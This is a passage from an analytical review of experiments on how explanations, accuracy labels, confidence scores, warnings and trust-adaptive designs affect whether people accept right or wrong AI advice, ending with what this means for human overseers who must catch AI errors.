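One reason for caution about the used-car result is that participants received a fixed £2.50 however well they did, so they gained no money by checking anything. Someone about to spend €14,000 of their own money would presumably check more carefully, although the explanations would still have given them little to check.

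### What separates the selective results

Task difficulty alone does not explain the pattern. Participants rated the difficulty of Matschak and colleagues' price task at 5.78 out of 7, yet explanations did not make them noticeably better at resisting the algorithm's errors. In the mazes, greater difficulty made explanations useful only when checking the explanation remained much easier than solving the maze. Written directions did not help even in the largest mazes.

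Making explanations easy to read is not enough either. The used-car explanations were one or two sentences long, and people had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing. But the reasons given for a wrong verdict could look much like those given for a right one, so reading them carefully would often not have shown that the verdict was wrong.

The most important condition therefore seems to be that the explanation contains something that looks different when the advice is wrong. The person must also be able to recognize that difference with much less effort than doing the task alone would take. The highlighted paths met both conditions, but the written directions met only the first. Highlighted words in a hotel review probably fall in between, since a reader can sometimes see that the AI relied on an irrelevant word but often can't tell whether a relevant word is evidence of a fake review.

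*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, found that inconsistencies within an explanation reduced people's reliance specifically on wrong answers. This result fits this account because even a non-expert can notice when an explanation contradicts itself.

The conclusion still depends heavily on the maze experiments, where the researchers wrote the explanations and made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. Real systems don't guarantee this, and a language model can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. None of these experiments separately varied how visible errors were and how much effort checking took in a realistic task.

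For used cars, one option would be to list recent sale prices of similar cars. If the AI rated €14,000 as reasonable but five comparable cars had sold for about €11,000, a buyer could see the problem without being an expert. The list would be less useful if the AI also chose the cars, because the same mistake could affect which ones it picked.

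## Telling people how accurate the system is and what it cannot see

Information about accuracy, like a list of comparable sale prices, can look different when a system is poor or an answer is likely to be wrong. A good system has a higher stated accuracy or a better track record than a poor one, which gives people a reason to use the good system and avoid the poor one. A confidence score, which is an AI's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, changes from case to case. A list of the inputs a system uses stays the same, but people can use it to tell when they know something relevant that the system doesn't.

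Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time and a person 70%. If that is all the person knows, the best policy is to follow the AI every time and be right 75% of the time. Now suppose the AI is right on 90% of one half of the cases and 60% of the other half, and displays these figures. A person who is equally good at both halves can follow the AI on the first and rely on themselves for the second:

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.80

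This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that the AI is right in 90% of the cases where it displays 90%, and so on. If it is right in only half of those cases, a person who believes the score loses 20 points of accuracy on them.

People also need to know how accurate they themselves are. In the stock-price experiment, the bad algorithm's stated error put people off much more once they had practised and seen their own errors.

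### Stated reliability in the soldier-detection studies

The soldier-detection task described earlier comes from experiments summarized in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report by Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001). In one, students saw each slide for about three quarters of a second, and about half the slides contained a soldier. A computer aid then displayed "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one, and the students gave their own answer. The aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the student's group, and each student knew the rate for their group.

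The journal article on this experiment, *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001), reports 91 students and 226 slides. Some students worked without an aid. The published test statistic implies that about 68 had one, or about 23 at each level of reliability.

The researchers measured misuse (relying on the aid too much) as the chance that a student was wrong when the aid was wrong, and disuse (relying on it too little) as the chance that a student was wrong when the aid was right. Misuse averaged 0.27 and disuse 0.13, and misuse was more common no matter how reliable the aid was.

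This is weaker evidence than it seems that people follow aids too much even when they know how inaccurate the aids are, because the index would show more misuse than disuse if the aid had any influence at all. A student who ignores the aid and is wrong on 20% of slides has misuse and disuse rates of 0.20, as long as the slides the aid gets wrong are no harder than the rest. If the student starts adopting the aid's answer in a tenth of disagreements, misuse rises to 0.28 and disuse falls to 0.18, even if the aid is excellent.

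A student who followed the 90% aid on every slide would have a misuse score of 1 and a disuse score of 0, but would be wrong on only 10% of slides. If the average scores of 0.27 and 0.13 applied to the students with that aid, they were wrong on about 14%:

0.9 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.144

They would have done better by always following it. Dzindolet and colleagues themselves define disuse as failing to rely on an aid when relying on it would pay, so by their own definition these students relied on the best aid too little. (The calculation is rough, because the researchers derived error rates from students' confidence ratings instead of simply counting wrong answers.)

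We can use the experiment to test whether aids with higher stated accuracy had more influence. If they did, the gap between the two scores should have widened with reliability. The researchers took their results to imply that reliability made no difference, but with 23 students per group, they had a good chance of detecting only a very large difference between two groups, of about 0.8 standard deviations. They also noted that students received the reliability figure early on, and that feedback after every slide might have had more effect.

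The report also describes studies from 1999 in which students answered before they saw the aid's answer. After 200 slides, some learned how many errors they and the aid had made. They then chose whether their own answers or the aid's would count on ten randomly chosen slides, and each correct answer on those slides earned them 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Among those who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81% chose their own answers. In a similar study by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

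Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the contrast to timing. When the aid's answer comes first, it can replace the person's own search, an effect they call automation bias. That may be right, but the experiments also measured different things. The same student could count as misusing the aid in the first experiment, for adopting its answer in a tenth of disagreements, and as disusing it in the second, for choosing their own answers over a better aid's.

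### Labels that help people choose between systems

Much better evidence about stated accuracy comes from *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), which simulated what economists call a "market for lemons", where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Participants worked on three tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could make the decision themselves or delegate it to an AI they chose from a pool of ten.

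Each AI had an accuracy score and a data quality score, which represented how well it would perform on new cases. The researchers varied how many of the AIs in each market were poor. Some participants saw no scores, others saw only the accuracy scores, and one group, in the market with the largest number of poor AIs, saw both.

Without accuracy scores, people delegated too little when few of the AIs were poor and too much when many were, and they learned only slightly over the ten rounds. The scores helped them avoid poor AIs and substantially improved their performance when the share of poor AIs was low or medium. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor AIs, but it was smaller when poor AIs dominated the market.

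The accuracy scores led people to delegate more to good systems and less to poor ones, but did not change how often they delegated overall. A company that measured only how often people used AI would have concluded that the scores had no effect.

An accuracy score can still mislead, because some AIs in the market could score well but perform badly on new cases, like the insurer's AI after the flood. People who saw only the accuracy scores could not rule this out.

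Seeing both scores solved that problem but left another. The fully informed participants avoided the poor AIs, yet delegated only about 58% of their decisions, although the AIs they chose were right 90% of the time. Erlei and colleagues put the loss at about 20% compared with delegating everything. If that loss is measured in right answers, people were right only about half the time on the decisions they kept:

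(0.8 × 0.90 − 0.58 × 0.90) ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.47

People can know which system is best and still use it too little. An employer who wants to correct that has to do more than publish accuracy figures.

### Track records that cover several tasks

Many systems do several tasks, some better than others. An honest track record would include the weaknesses, which might make people trust the system less even on tasks it does well. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 611 people in the US and the UK.

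Participants played a farmer and used sunshine, temperature and wind speed to forecast how much water two fictional crops needed. For the easy crop, they got a hint to ignore temperature and focus on wind. For the hard crop, they had to work out the pattern themselves. They studied the AI's forecasts and errors from 20 past rounds, then made ten practice forecasts with feedback. In each of ten paid rounds, they made a forecast for each crop and decided, without seeing the AI's forecast, whether to use it instead.

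At its best, the AI was off by about 2.5 units, while people were off by 8 or 9 on the easy crop and 12 to 14 on the hard one. Some participants had an AI that was this accurate on both crops. Others had one that was this accurate on one crop but made larger errors than most people on the other.

The researchers also varied the pattern of unpredictable fluctuations in the crops' needs. The needs either fluctuated slightly every time, or usually stayed the same and occasionally fluctuated a lot. The table shows how often people delegated forecasts to the AI for a crop it was good at forecasting.

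| Crop | Unpredictable fluctuation | AI good at both crops | AI poor at the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small, constant | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Large, rare | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Small, constant | 78% | 73% |
| Hard | Large, rare | 71% | 82% |

Seeing the AI's errors on the hard crop reduced delegation for the easy crop by 11 points in both settings. Delegating less was a mistake, because people had already seen 30 rounds of the AI's performance on the easy crop. It added about 0.6 units to their average error. For the hard crop, delegation rose significantly in one setting, which surprised the researchers, and the difference in the other setting could be due to chance. People may have found the AI's good forecasts more impressive next to its bad ones, but the rise was one result among four, and I would want to see it replicated before relying on it.

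People did respond to the AI's quality on the task they were doing. When it was poor at the easy crop, only 10% to 20% of those who forecast better than the AI relied on it, while those who forecast worse still delegated about 55% of the time. For the hard crop, delegation fell by similar amounts among people who were better than the AI and people who were worse. Erlei and colleagues conclude that people without a useful forecasting rule of their own couldn't judge whether they or the AI would do better. A track record therefore helped people tell good systems from poor ones mainly when they also had a good idea of their own ability.

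Professional forecasters seem to respond to track records too. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) summarize their research from the *Journal of Operations Management*. The research includes about 575,000 field observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one. Planners made smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved, and they tended to adjust forecasts in the right direction.

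The field data come from real work, so they are a valuable check on experiments with students and online participants. But nobody randomly assigned planners to a good or a poor algorithm, and planners may have adjusted less over time for other reasons, such as growing used to the system. Adjusting in the right direction also doesn't prove that they could spot errors, because unusually high forecasts are often too high. A planner who pulled every extreme forecast towards the average would be right about the direction more often than not.

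### When a name stands in for a track record

People often have no accuracy figures and judge an adviser by what kind it is. McKinley and colleagues also ran two laboratory experiments, in which people reacted more strongly to errors in forecasts from "AI" than in forecasts from a traditional model with identical performance. The researchers think this is because people expect more of AI and are more disappointed when it fails. The "AI" label could therefore make people quicker to correct a poor system, but it could also make them overcorrect a good one after a short run of poor forecasts.

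In *Do People Rely on ChatGPT More Than Their Peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), students in Osaka read news articles that mixed human writing with text from GPT-2, an early language model, and estimated how much of each article a human had written. They then saw an estimate from ChatGPT or from other students and could revise their own. They gave ChatGPT's advice more weight than the other students'.

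ChatGPT's advice was also better, so giving it more weight helped. As expected, people improved mainly when they relied on high-quality advice. The experiment compared a better adviser with a worse one under their real names, so it can't show what students would have done with bad advice from ChatGPT. Bad advice is a real risk because the quality of AI detectors varies enormously. Fu and Hanaki cite one study in which GPT-4 was more than 95% accurate on fake news articles, and well-known cases in which detectors attributed the US Constitution to an AI.

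A further experiment suggests that reliance can also change with a system's reputation. Students in that experiment gave linguistic experts more weight than they gave ChatGPT, but less than ChatGPT had received in the earlier experiment. Fu and Hanaki attribute this to changing beliefs about how well AI can detect AI. Stating the particular detector's accuracy would guide people better than giving its name.

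### Confidence scores

Unlike a system's overall accuracy, confidence scores can help people judge individual answers. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, tested these scores with systems that performed worse than people, about as well, and better.

The researchers asked 135 online participants to sort blurred or distorted images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. For each of 192 images, participants answered, saw advice from one of three AIs, answered again and then learned the right category. The researchers built the AIs from the same neural network by giving it different amounts of extra training on distorted images. Classifier A had no extra training and was much less accurate than humans, B had a little and was about as accurate, and C had the most and was more accurate.

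About half the participants saw only the AI's top answer, highlighted in green. The others saw all 16 categories shaded from white to dark green according to the AI's confidence in each. Each participant used one classifier and one display throughout. The table shows the effect of the confidence display compared with seeing only the top answer.

| Classifier | Odds of a right final answer | Odds of changing the first answer |
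|---|---|---|
| A (worse than people) | Down 23% | Up 56% |
| B (about as good) | No significant change | Up 41% |
| C (better than people) | Up 14% | Down 30% |

These are changes in odds, not percentage points. If people who saw only the top answer were right 70% of the time, the display would lower their accuracy to about 64% with classifier A and raise it to about 73% with C. If they changed 20% of their first answers, the display would raise that share to about 28% with A and lower it to about 15% with C.

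The display failed to help people choose between systems, because they followed the best classifier less and the worst classifier more. It still made them more accurate with the best classifier, but it made them less accurate with the worst.

The results for A and B are what a general rise in reliance would produce. As shown earlier, how such a rise affects accuracy depends on how much better or worse the AI is than the person. A was worse than people, so accuracy should fall, while B was about as good, so accuracy should hardly change. This reasoning still holds with 16 categories when people switch to the AI's top answer, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy.

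Classifier C was an exception to that pattern. It was better than people, so switching to its answers less often, whether those answers were right or wrong, should have made people less accurate. They became more accurate, which suggests that they chose better when to switch. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues propose that people who were sure of their own answer kept it when they saw that the AI was unsure. In their data, the display reduced switching to classifier C when people were confident in their first answer. This is indirect evidence that confidence scores helped people tell right outputs from wrong ones, because the researchers did not report switches to right and wrong answers separately.

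They attribute the difference between A and C to calibration. Classifier A's confidence scores matched its actual accuracy least well, so people who believed them made mistakes. But A was also the least accurate classifier, so the experiment can't separate the effect of poor calibration from that of low accuracy. To do that, someone would need to test an inaccurate classifier that reliably displays low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Such a classifier might be useful, because people would know when to ignore it.

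The confidence display also showed people the AI's second and third choices, so they may have been reacting to those suggestions rather than the confidence scores. Each group had only 20 to 24 people, so a few unusually skilled or careless people could account for an effect as small as the 14% rise for classifier C. The published margins of error may be too narrow, because they are about what they would be if all of the roughly 8,000 to 9,000 decisions for each classifier were independent, but each person made 192 of them.

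In every group, people's final answers were more accurate on average than the ones they gave before seeing any advice. The confidence display reduced the benefit of advice from classifier A, the poor classifier, but did not eliminate it.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that showing an AI as more confident than it really is can improve people's performance, even when its original confidence scores were well calibrated.

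Inflating the AI's displayed confidence makes sense if people are too reluctant to follow it. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time but follows an AI only when it displays at least 90% confidence. On cases where the AI is right 80% of the time, raising the displayed figure from 80% to 90% would make this person follow it and gain 10 points of accuracy over deciding alone. If the AI's accuracy on those cases later fell to 55% and the display stayed the same, the person would lose 15 points compared with deciding alone. Inflated confidence works like the insurer's banner, but it also removes the information people would need to notice the problem.

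### When the person knows something the algorithm doesn't

A confidence score reflects only the information the AI has. An AI can assign high confidence to a sales forecast because it has no information about an upcoming closure of the road outside the shop. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied how people combine a forecast with relevant information that the algorithm lacks.

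They expected people to use "naive advice weighting", which means averaging their own forecast with the algorithm's and giving the algorithm's forecast the same weight every time, whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. People who do this follow the algorithm too closely when their own information is valuable and not closely enough when it isn't.

For example, an ice cream shop's algorithm forecasts Saturday sales from past sales, price and season. The manager tends to overestimate sales by 20 ice creams, but knows when there is a street festival, which adds 60 sales.

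| | Ordinary Saturday | Festival Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own forecast | 120 | 180 |
| Halfway between them | 110 | 140 |
| Algorithm's forecast plus festival sales | 100 | 160 |
| Actual sales | 100 | 160 |

Going halfway every time makes the manager 10 too high on ordinary Saturdays, when there was no reason to change the algorithm's forecast at all. On festival Saturdays, it throws away half of the 60 extra sales and leaves the manager 20 too low. No constant weight solves this. If the two kinds of Saturday are equally common, the best one is 0.25 on the algorithm, which is exactly right for festivals but 15 too high otherwise. The manager does better with a different rule:

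final forecast = algorithm's forecast + effect of what only the person knows

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. They confirmed that participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions the same weight for every product, and found that this increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

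This is only a tendency. In the Osaka experiment, students were more likely to adjust their first estimate when the advice was far from it, but those who did moved a smaller part of the way towards the advice. The weight they gave the advice therefore varied with its distance from their own estimate, which isn't a reliable sign of which estimate is more accurate.

In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tested feature transparency, which means telling people which inputs the algorithm uses, without necessarily revealing anything else about how it works. Feature transparency reduced prediction error by 25% because people got better at deciding when and how far to depart from the algorithm's predictions.

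The ice cream shop shows why such a list matters. If the manager sees that the algorithm doesn't use a calendar of local events, it makes sense to add 60 for the festival. If the algorithm does use one, its forecast will already be about 160, and adding 60 would raise it to 220. Without the list, the manager can't tell which is true, so adding half of the 60 is an understandable compromise.

This is the strongest evidence that this family of interventions helps people tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones. Unlike the reasons that GPT-5.1 gave for its verdicts on used cars, a list of inputs points people towards evidence outside the system, so it can help only if they have such evidence. In the student-forecasting task, participants saw the same facts as the model, so a list of its inputs would have shown them only that they had nothing to add.

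A third experiment steered people away from averaging altogether, so that they would depart from the algorithm only because of their private information. This reduced error by 34%. John Aloysius, a researcher on the demand-forecasting study, recommends training planners similarly. According to McKinley and colleagues, he thinks planners should step in only when they know about a special event missing from the system's data, such as a supplier strike.

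The advice assumes that the algorithm is good at everything except the special events. Balakrishnan and colleagues start from an algorithm that predicts better than people on average, and the advice works well in that case. But if the ice cream shop's algorithm is poor and forecasts 60 every Saturday, adding only the festival sales gives 60 on ordinary Saturdays and 120 on festival ones, which is 40 too low both times. The naive method of going halfway gives 90 and 120, which is much closer on ordinary Saturdays and just as far off on festival ones.

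The manager can't detect this problem from the list of inputs, because a poor algorithm may use the same inputs as a good one. They would also need the algorithm's record on ordinary Saturdays. After a few weeks of forecasts that were 40 too low, they could add 40 to each forecast, and another 60 when there was a festival.

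## Making people more careful, and adapting to how much they trust

The interventions described so far mostly aim to make people use an algorithm more. Designers who worry about overreliance try to make people more careful, with warnings, exercises in finding errors, and steps that make advice slower or harder to accept. If these measures reduced acceptance of only wrong advice, the trade-off would seem to be specific to attempts to build trust. If they also reduce acceptance of right advice, the underlying problem is that people can't tell which advice is right, so anything that changes how much they rely on the algorithm affects their use of both good and bad advice.

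### Three ways to discourage reliance on a chatbot

Bo, Wan and Anderson ran the fullest test in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, with 400 people recruited online. Each participant answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. For each question, they answered, read advice written by the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers supplied good and bad advice equally often, so the results don't reflect GPT-4o's real accuracy.

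A control group saw the advice with a short explanation. Three other groups, of about 100 people each, saw altered versions:

- Disclaimer. The advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
- Highlighted uncertainty. Red and pink shading marked the words to which the model had given a low probability as it wrote them.
- Implicit answer. The advice argued for an answer without stating it. For the jars, it left out the last step of the calculation.

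Each cell in the table shows how often people followed advice that would have improved their answer, then how often they followed advice that would not have, with the appropriate reliance ratio in brackets. For the jars, "following" could mean moving any distance towards the advice, moving more than halfway to it, or adopting it almost completely.

| Task | Control | Disclaimer | Highlighted uncertainty | Implicit answer |
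|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 66% / 56% (1.17) | 71% / 44% (1.62) | 52% / 38% (1.35) | 58% / 37% (1.54) |
| Jars, any move | 91% / 85% (1.07) | 91% / 78% (1.17) | 93% / 77% (1.20) | 67% / 57% (1.18) |
| Jars, over half | 80% / 61% (1.32) | 74% / 53% (1.38) | 80% / 58% (1.37) | 45% / 45% (1.01) |
| Jars, full adoption | 47% / 32% (1.45) | 39% / 21% (1.91) | 30% / 23% (1.34) | 34% / 33% (1.03) |

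On the logic questions, highlighting reduced switching to wrong advice by 18 points but also reduced switching to right advice by 14 points. The implicit answer reduced switching to wrong advice by 19 points and to right advice by 8. Only the reductions in switching to wrong advice were statistically significant, and neither intervention significantly improved the ratio.

With the disclaimer, people switched to wrong advice 12 points less often and to right advice 5 points more often. The rise in the ratio was the only significant improvement in it on either task (p = 0.04).

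It is weak evidence, though, because the researchers did not correct for running multiple tests. If none of the three interventions had any effect on either task, six independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 26% of the time. The p-values also appear to be one-sided. Two comparisons had p-values of 0.4 and 0.5 even though the intervention and control groups had nearly the same rate, and a two-sided test would give values close to 1. A two-sided p-value for the disclaimer would be about 0.08.

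The implicit answer backfired on the jars. The control group moved more than halfway towards good advice 80% of the time and towards bad advice 61% of the time. Among people who had to finish the calculation themselves, both figures were 45%, so they followed good advice no more often than bad. (The published p-value for the fall from 80% to 45% is 0.17, presumably a misprint, since chance would rarely produce so large a fall in groups of this size.) This group also spent much longer on the advice. Bo and colleagues suggest that many thought the arithmetic wasn't worth the effort.

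The disclaimer was the same every time, so it may have helped people tell right advice from wrong by prompting them to check the advice. They could do this because a logic question contains everything needed to check an answer, unlike a photograph in which some of the chickpeas to be counted are hidden. The experiment did not test this explanation. Participants also saw the disclaimer only four times, and people who see it every day may learn to ignore it.

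### Warnings when people can check, and when they can't

The best evidence that a warning can work selectively comes from a task people could easily do alone. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students classified fictional tissue samples as positive or negative based on whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI labelled 60 samples for them. It was wrong on all ten samples that had 40% dark cells and right on the other 50.

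Some students read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. On the ten samples that the AI got wrong, the error rate was 13% for students warned about errors, 20% for those told how often the AI was correct, and 29% for those told nothing. On the equally difficult samples with 60% dark cells, where the AI was right, the rates were 7%, 6% and 5%. Compared with saying nothing, the warning therefore prevented many mistakes and caused few. The difference between the warned and uninformed students was significant only in the later half of the ten samples, and error rates did not differ significantly between the two groups told about the AI's accuracy.

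However, these students could classify almost every sample correctly without the AI, so the experiment could barely have detected any harm from rejecting correct advice. In a later experiment in the same paper, people who received both a warning and the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

By contrast, a warning made little difference in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026). In this study, 186 medical students read three cases, each written to fit two diagnoses. After a student chose one diagnosis, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses when they saw a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and 15.3% when they didn't.

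The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so checking could not reveal which diagnosis was wrong. The students also rarely followed the advice, so a warning had little room to reduce how often they did. The true rate with the warning could plausibly be anything from about 8% to 32%.

The sceptical instruction that Peters and Scharlau tested had little effect either, and that effect was mostly unhelpful. It told people that the AI's errors could be obvious to humans, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The 131 participants then classified geometric shapes or judged whether images were real, and the accuracy of the AI's advice fell from about 90% to 45% at its worst.

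People who read the sceptical instruction accepted 85.1% of the right advice and 44.2% of the wrong advice, compared with 85.9% and 46.0% for people who read the neutral instruction. In the signal detection analysis, right advice improved the sceptical group's performance slightly less than the neutral group's, and wrong advice harmed both groups about equally. Overall, the sceptical group gained slightly less from the AI, although the two groups performed about equally well while the advice was at its worst. The instruction helped in only one of the four versions of the experiment.

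Peters and Scharlau note that people read this instruction only once, before the task began, and that a reminder beside each piece of advice might work better.

### Practice at finding the system's errors

Training might teach people what errors look like. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested this in *To Err Is AI!* with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants judged ten reviews with an AI's help, worked through eight more, and then judged another ten. For three of the four groups, the middle eight reviews were a debugging exercise in which people corrected the words that the AI had highlighted as evidence, said whether its answer was right, and received feedback on both.

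After the exercise, people switched to correct advice less often (30% of the time, down from 38%) and to wrong advice slightly more often (39%, up from 36%). Their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, and they became no better at estimating how often the AI was right. A control group did the same eight reviews without the exercise, and its changes did not differ significantly from these. The exercise may therefore not have caused the changes, but there is no sign that it helped.

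The choice of examples may partly explain this. The AI was wrong on four of the eight practice reviews but on only two in each set of ten. People already underestimated the AI, guessing that it was right on about 58% of reviews when it was right on 80%. An exercise with four errors would need about 20 reviews to match the AI's actual accuracy. Switching to correct advice fell most in the group that saw the errors first, from 43% to 29%, although the order of the examples made no significant difference.

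### Friction and payment

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) studied "cognitive forcing", which adds friction to a decision, such as asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. This reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and cognitive forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

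The results vary with the task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forms of cognitive forcing did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and another 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Some received only part of an explanation, to make them think about the rest. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who got no explanation, but more than people who got a full one. Withholding part of an explanation seems to be counterproductive when the full explanation makes errors easy to see.

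Overreliance can also fall solely because people raise their threshold for accepting advice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI systems that recommend an answer with "hypothesis-driven" ones, which help people weigh the possible answers. Overall accuracy was similar, but people, including experts, demanded less evidence when the system made a recommendation. Withholding the recommendation therefore changed the kinds of mistakes people made more than the number of mistakes.

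Paying people for accuracy also makes them more careful. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants relied on an AI less and overrode it more when they were paid for correct answers. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, payment raised accuracy from 9% to 16%, still well below the 27% that people achieved without AI. But the researchers had deliberately chosen a model that was usually wrong on these questions, so ignoring it for almost any reason would have improved accuracy. The result therefore doesn't show whether payment would also make people reject good advice, just as testing reassurance only with an accurate AI doesn't show whether it would make people accept bad advice.

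### Responding to the user's current trust

A warning shown to everyone also reaches people who already trust the system too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason instead made the intervention depend on how much each person trusted the AI at that moment.

People worked through 30 problems each. One group answered science questions with two options, and a smaller group of doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

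When the AI contradicted them, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust in it was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. We would expect this pattern if trust sets the threshold for accepting advice, but it doesn't prove that, because only 20 doctors provided these data and those who trusted the AI most may have differed in other ways, such as knowing less about the diseases.

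The researchers then tested several responses:

- When trust was 4 or lower, the AI added a few sentences supporting its answer. In these moments, underreliance fell by 13% to 31% and final accuracy rose by 10% to 19%, depending on the task.
- When trust was above 8, the AI added reasons why its answer might be wrong. Overreliance fell by 10% to 23% and accuracy rose by 8% to 20%.
- When trust was above 8, the screen made people wait ten seconds before they gave a final answer. This also reduced overreliance and improved accuracy on the science questions.
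- When trust was low, a ten-second message said that the AI was thinking. This did not help.

Showing the doctors these supporting explanations for every case made their diagnoses less accurate, perhaps because they saw many convincing arguments for wrong diagnoses.

### More selective, or only less extreme?

The accuracy results suggest that these interventions did more than move people away from extreme levels of reliance. On the science questions, people working alone were right 67% of the time, and the better of the two simulated AIs was right 71% of the time. If the AI's mistakes were independent of people's, it was right in about 55% of disagreements. Following it 20 percentage points more often, whether or not it was right, would have raised accuracy in those disagreements by only about 2 percentage points.

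An experiment with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1, had a similar result. When the model adapted its explanations, the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates in moments of low or high trust fell from 83.5% to 68.2%.

The gap between how often people switched to right advice and how often they switched to wrong advice is 100% minus this sum, so it rose from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points. It would not have changed if reliance had risen or fallen equally for right and wrong advice.

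The trust rating only determined when people saw the extra reasons, so it can't have shown them which answers were wrong. But people could judge the reasons themselves. In one example, the AI correctly answers that water dissolves salts because of its strong polarity, and the counter-argument is that low pH could help with certain salts. Someone who remembers some chemistry can see that this is a weak objection. The forced pause gave no reasons, so if its benefit is real, people must have had relevant knowledge they weren't using.

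These results need repeating with more people, because each group had only 20 or 30 participants and a few of them could account for many of the low-trust decisions. The interventions may also have changed people's later trust. If supporting explanations won over some doubters, their later decisions would no longer count as low-trust, so the comparison would be between somewhat different kinds of people.

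### What an adaptive system has to know

The system in these experiments tracked trust by having users report it after every problem. Users also always learned the right answer, so they could keep revising their trust. People rarely get feedback that quickly at work. A doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was correct, or never find out.

Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from records of the interaction, such as how often the AI had recently been right. None of their five methods scored above 0.5 on F1, which combines the share of flagged moments that are correct with the share of real ones that are flagged. At 0.5, a method could be wrong about half the moments it flags as high-trust and miss half of the real ones. The system would then often show arguments against its own answer to someone who already doubted it.

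Knowing how much a user trusts an AI isn't enough to decide whether to show counter-arguments, because high trust may be justified. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and its user 70%. If counter-arguments made this user switch to the AI's answer ten percentage points less often, regardless of whether that answer was right, the user's accuracy would fall by 2.5 points. The fixed cut-offs in *Adjust for Trust* would trigger the counter-arguments anyway.

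The prototype *CRiDiT* (2026) compares the user's trust with an estimate of the system's trustworthiness. It shows a reminder to verify the output carefully if trust is too high, and a message that the system performs well in general if trust is too low. But the estimate comes from observers' judgements and a formula that the designers chose to produce plausible results, and does not measure the quality of the output. Both messages are also general, so even with a perfect estimate they would correct how much people rely on the system without helping them recognize which answers are wrong.

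## What it means for people who must catch AI errors

Someone who takes advice from an AI will often make better decisions by following a good system more closely. An overseer has a different job. The AI already produces the decisions, and as Schoeffer and colleagues explain, people are usually given the power to override it so that they can correct its wrong recommendations. An overseer who accepts every recommendation corrects none of them, and so adds nothing to the decisions, however accurate they are.

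An overseer's one contribution is to correct the AI's errors, and people do less of this if they rely on the AI more whether or not it is right. There were signs of this in the used-car experiment, where people overrode fewer of the AI's errors after seeing its separate assessments, and among the doctors, who accepted more misdiagnoses when they trusted the AI highly.

### When errors are rare

A large gain in accuracy can hide the problem. In an invented example, a hospital's AI recommends doses for 10,000 prescriptions and gets 1% of them wrong. A pharmacist reviews every one. Overriding a correct dose delays the prescription while the pharmacist phones the doctor.

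At first the pharmacist is wary, and catches 40 of the 100 wrong doses but overrides 495 of the 9,900 right ones. Then the hospital holds a training session and truthfully stresses that the system is right 99% of the time. Afterwards the pharmacist catches 20 wrong doses and overrides 99 right ones.

| | No pharmacist | Before the session | After the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses caught | 0 | 40 | 20 |
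| Wrong doses not caught | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Needless overrides | 0 | 495 | 99 |
| Total errors | 100 | 555 | 179 |

The session cut total errors by two thirds, but 20 more patients received a wrong dose. Whether that was worth it depends on how bad each kind of error is:

396 fewer needless overrides ÷ 20 more uncaught errors = 19.8

The session did harm overall if an uncaught error is more than 19.8 times as bad as a needless override. The true ratio is probably much higher, because a wrong dose can put someone in hospital, while a needless override requires a phone call.

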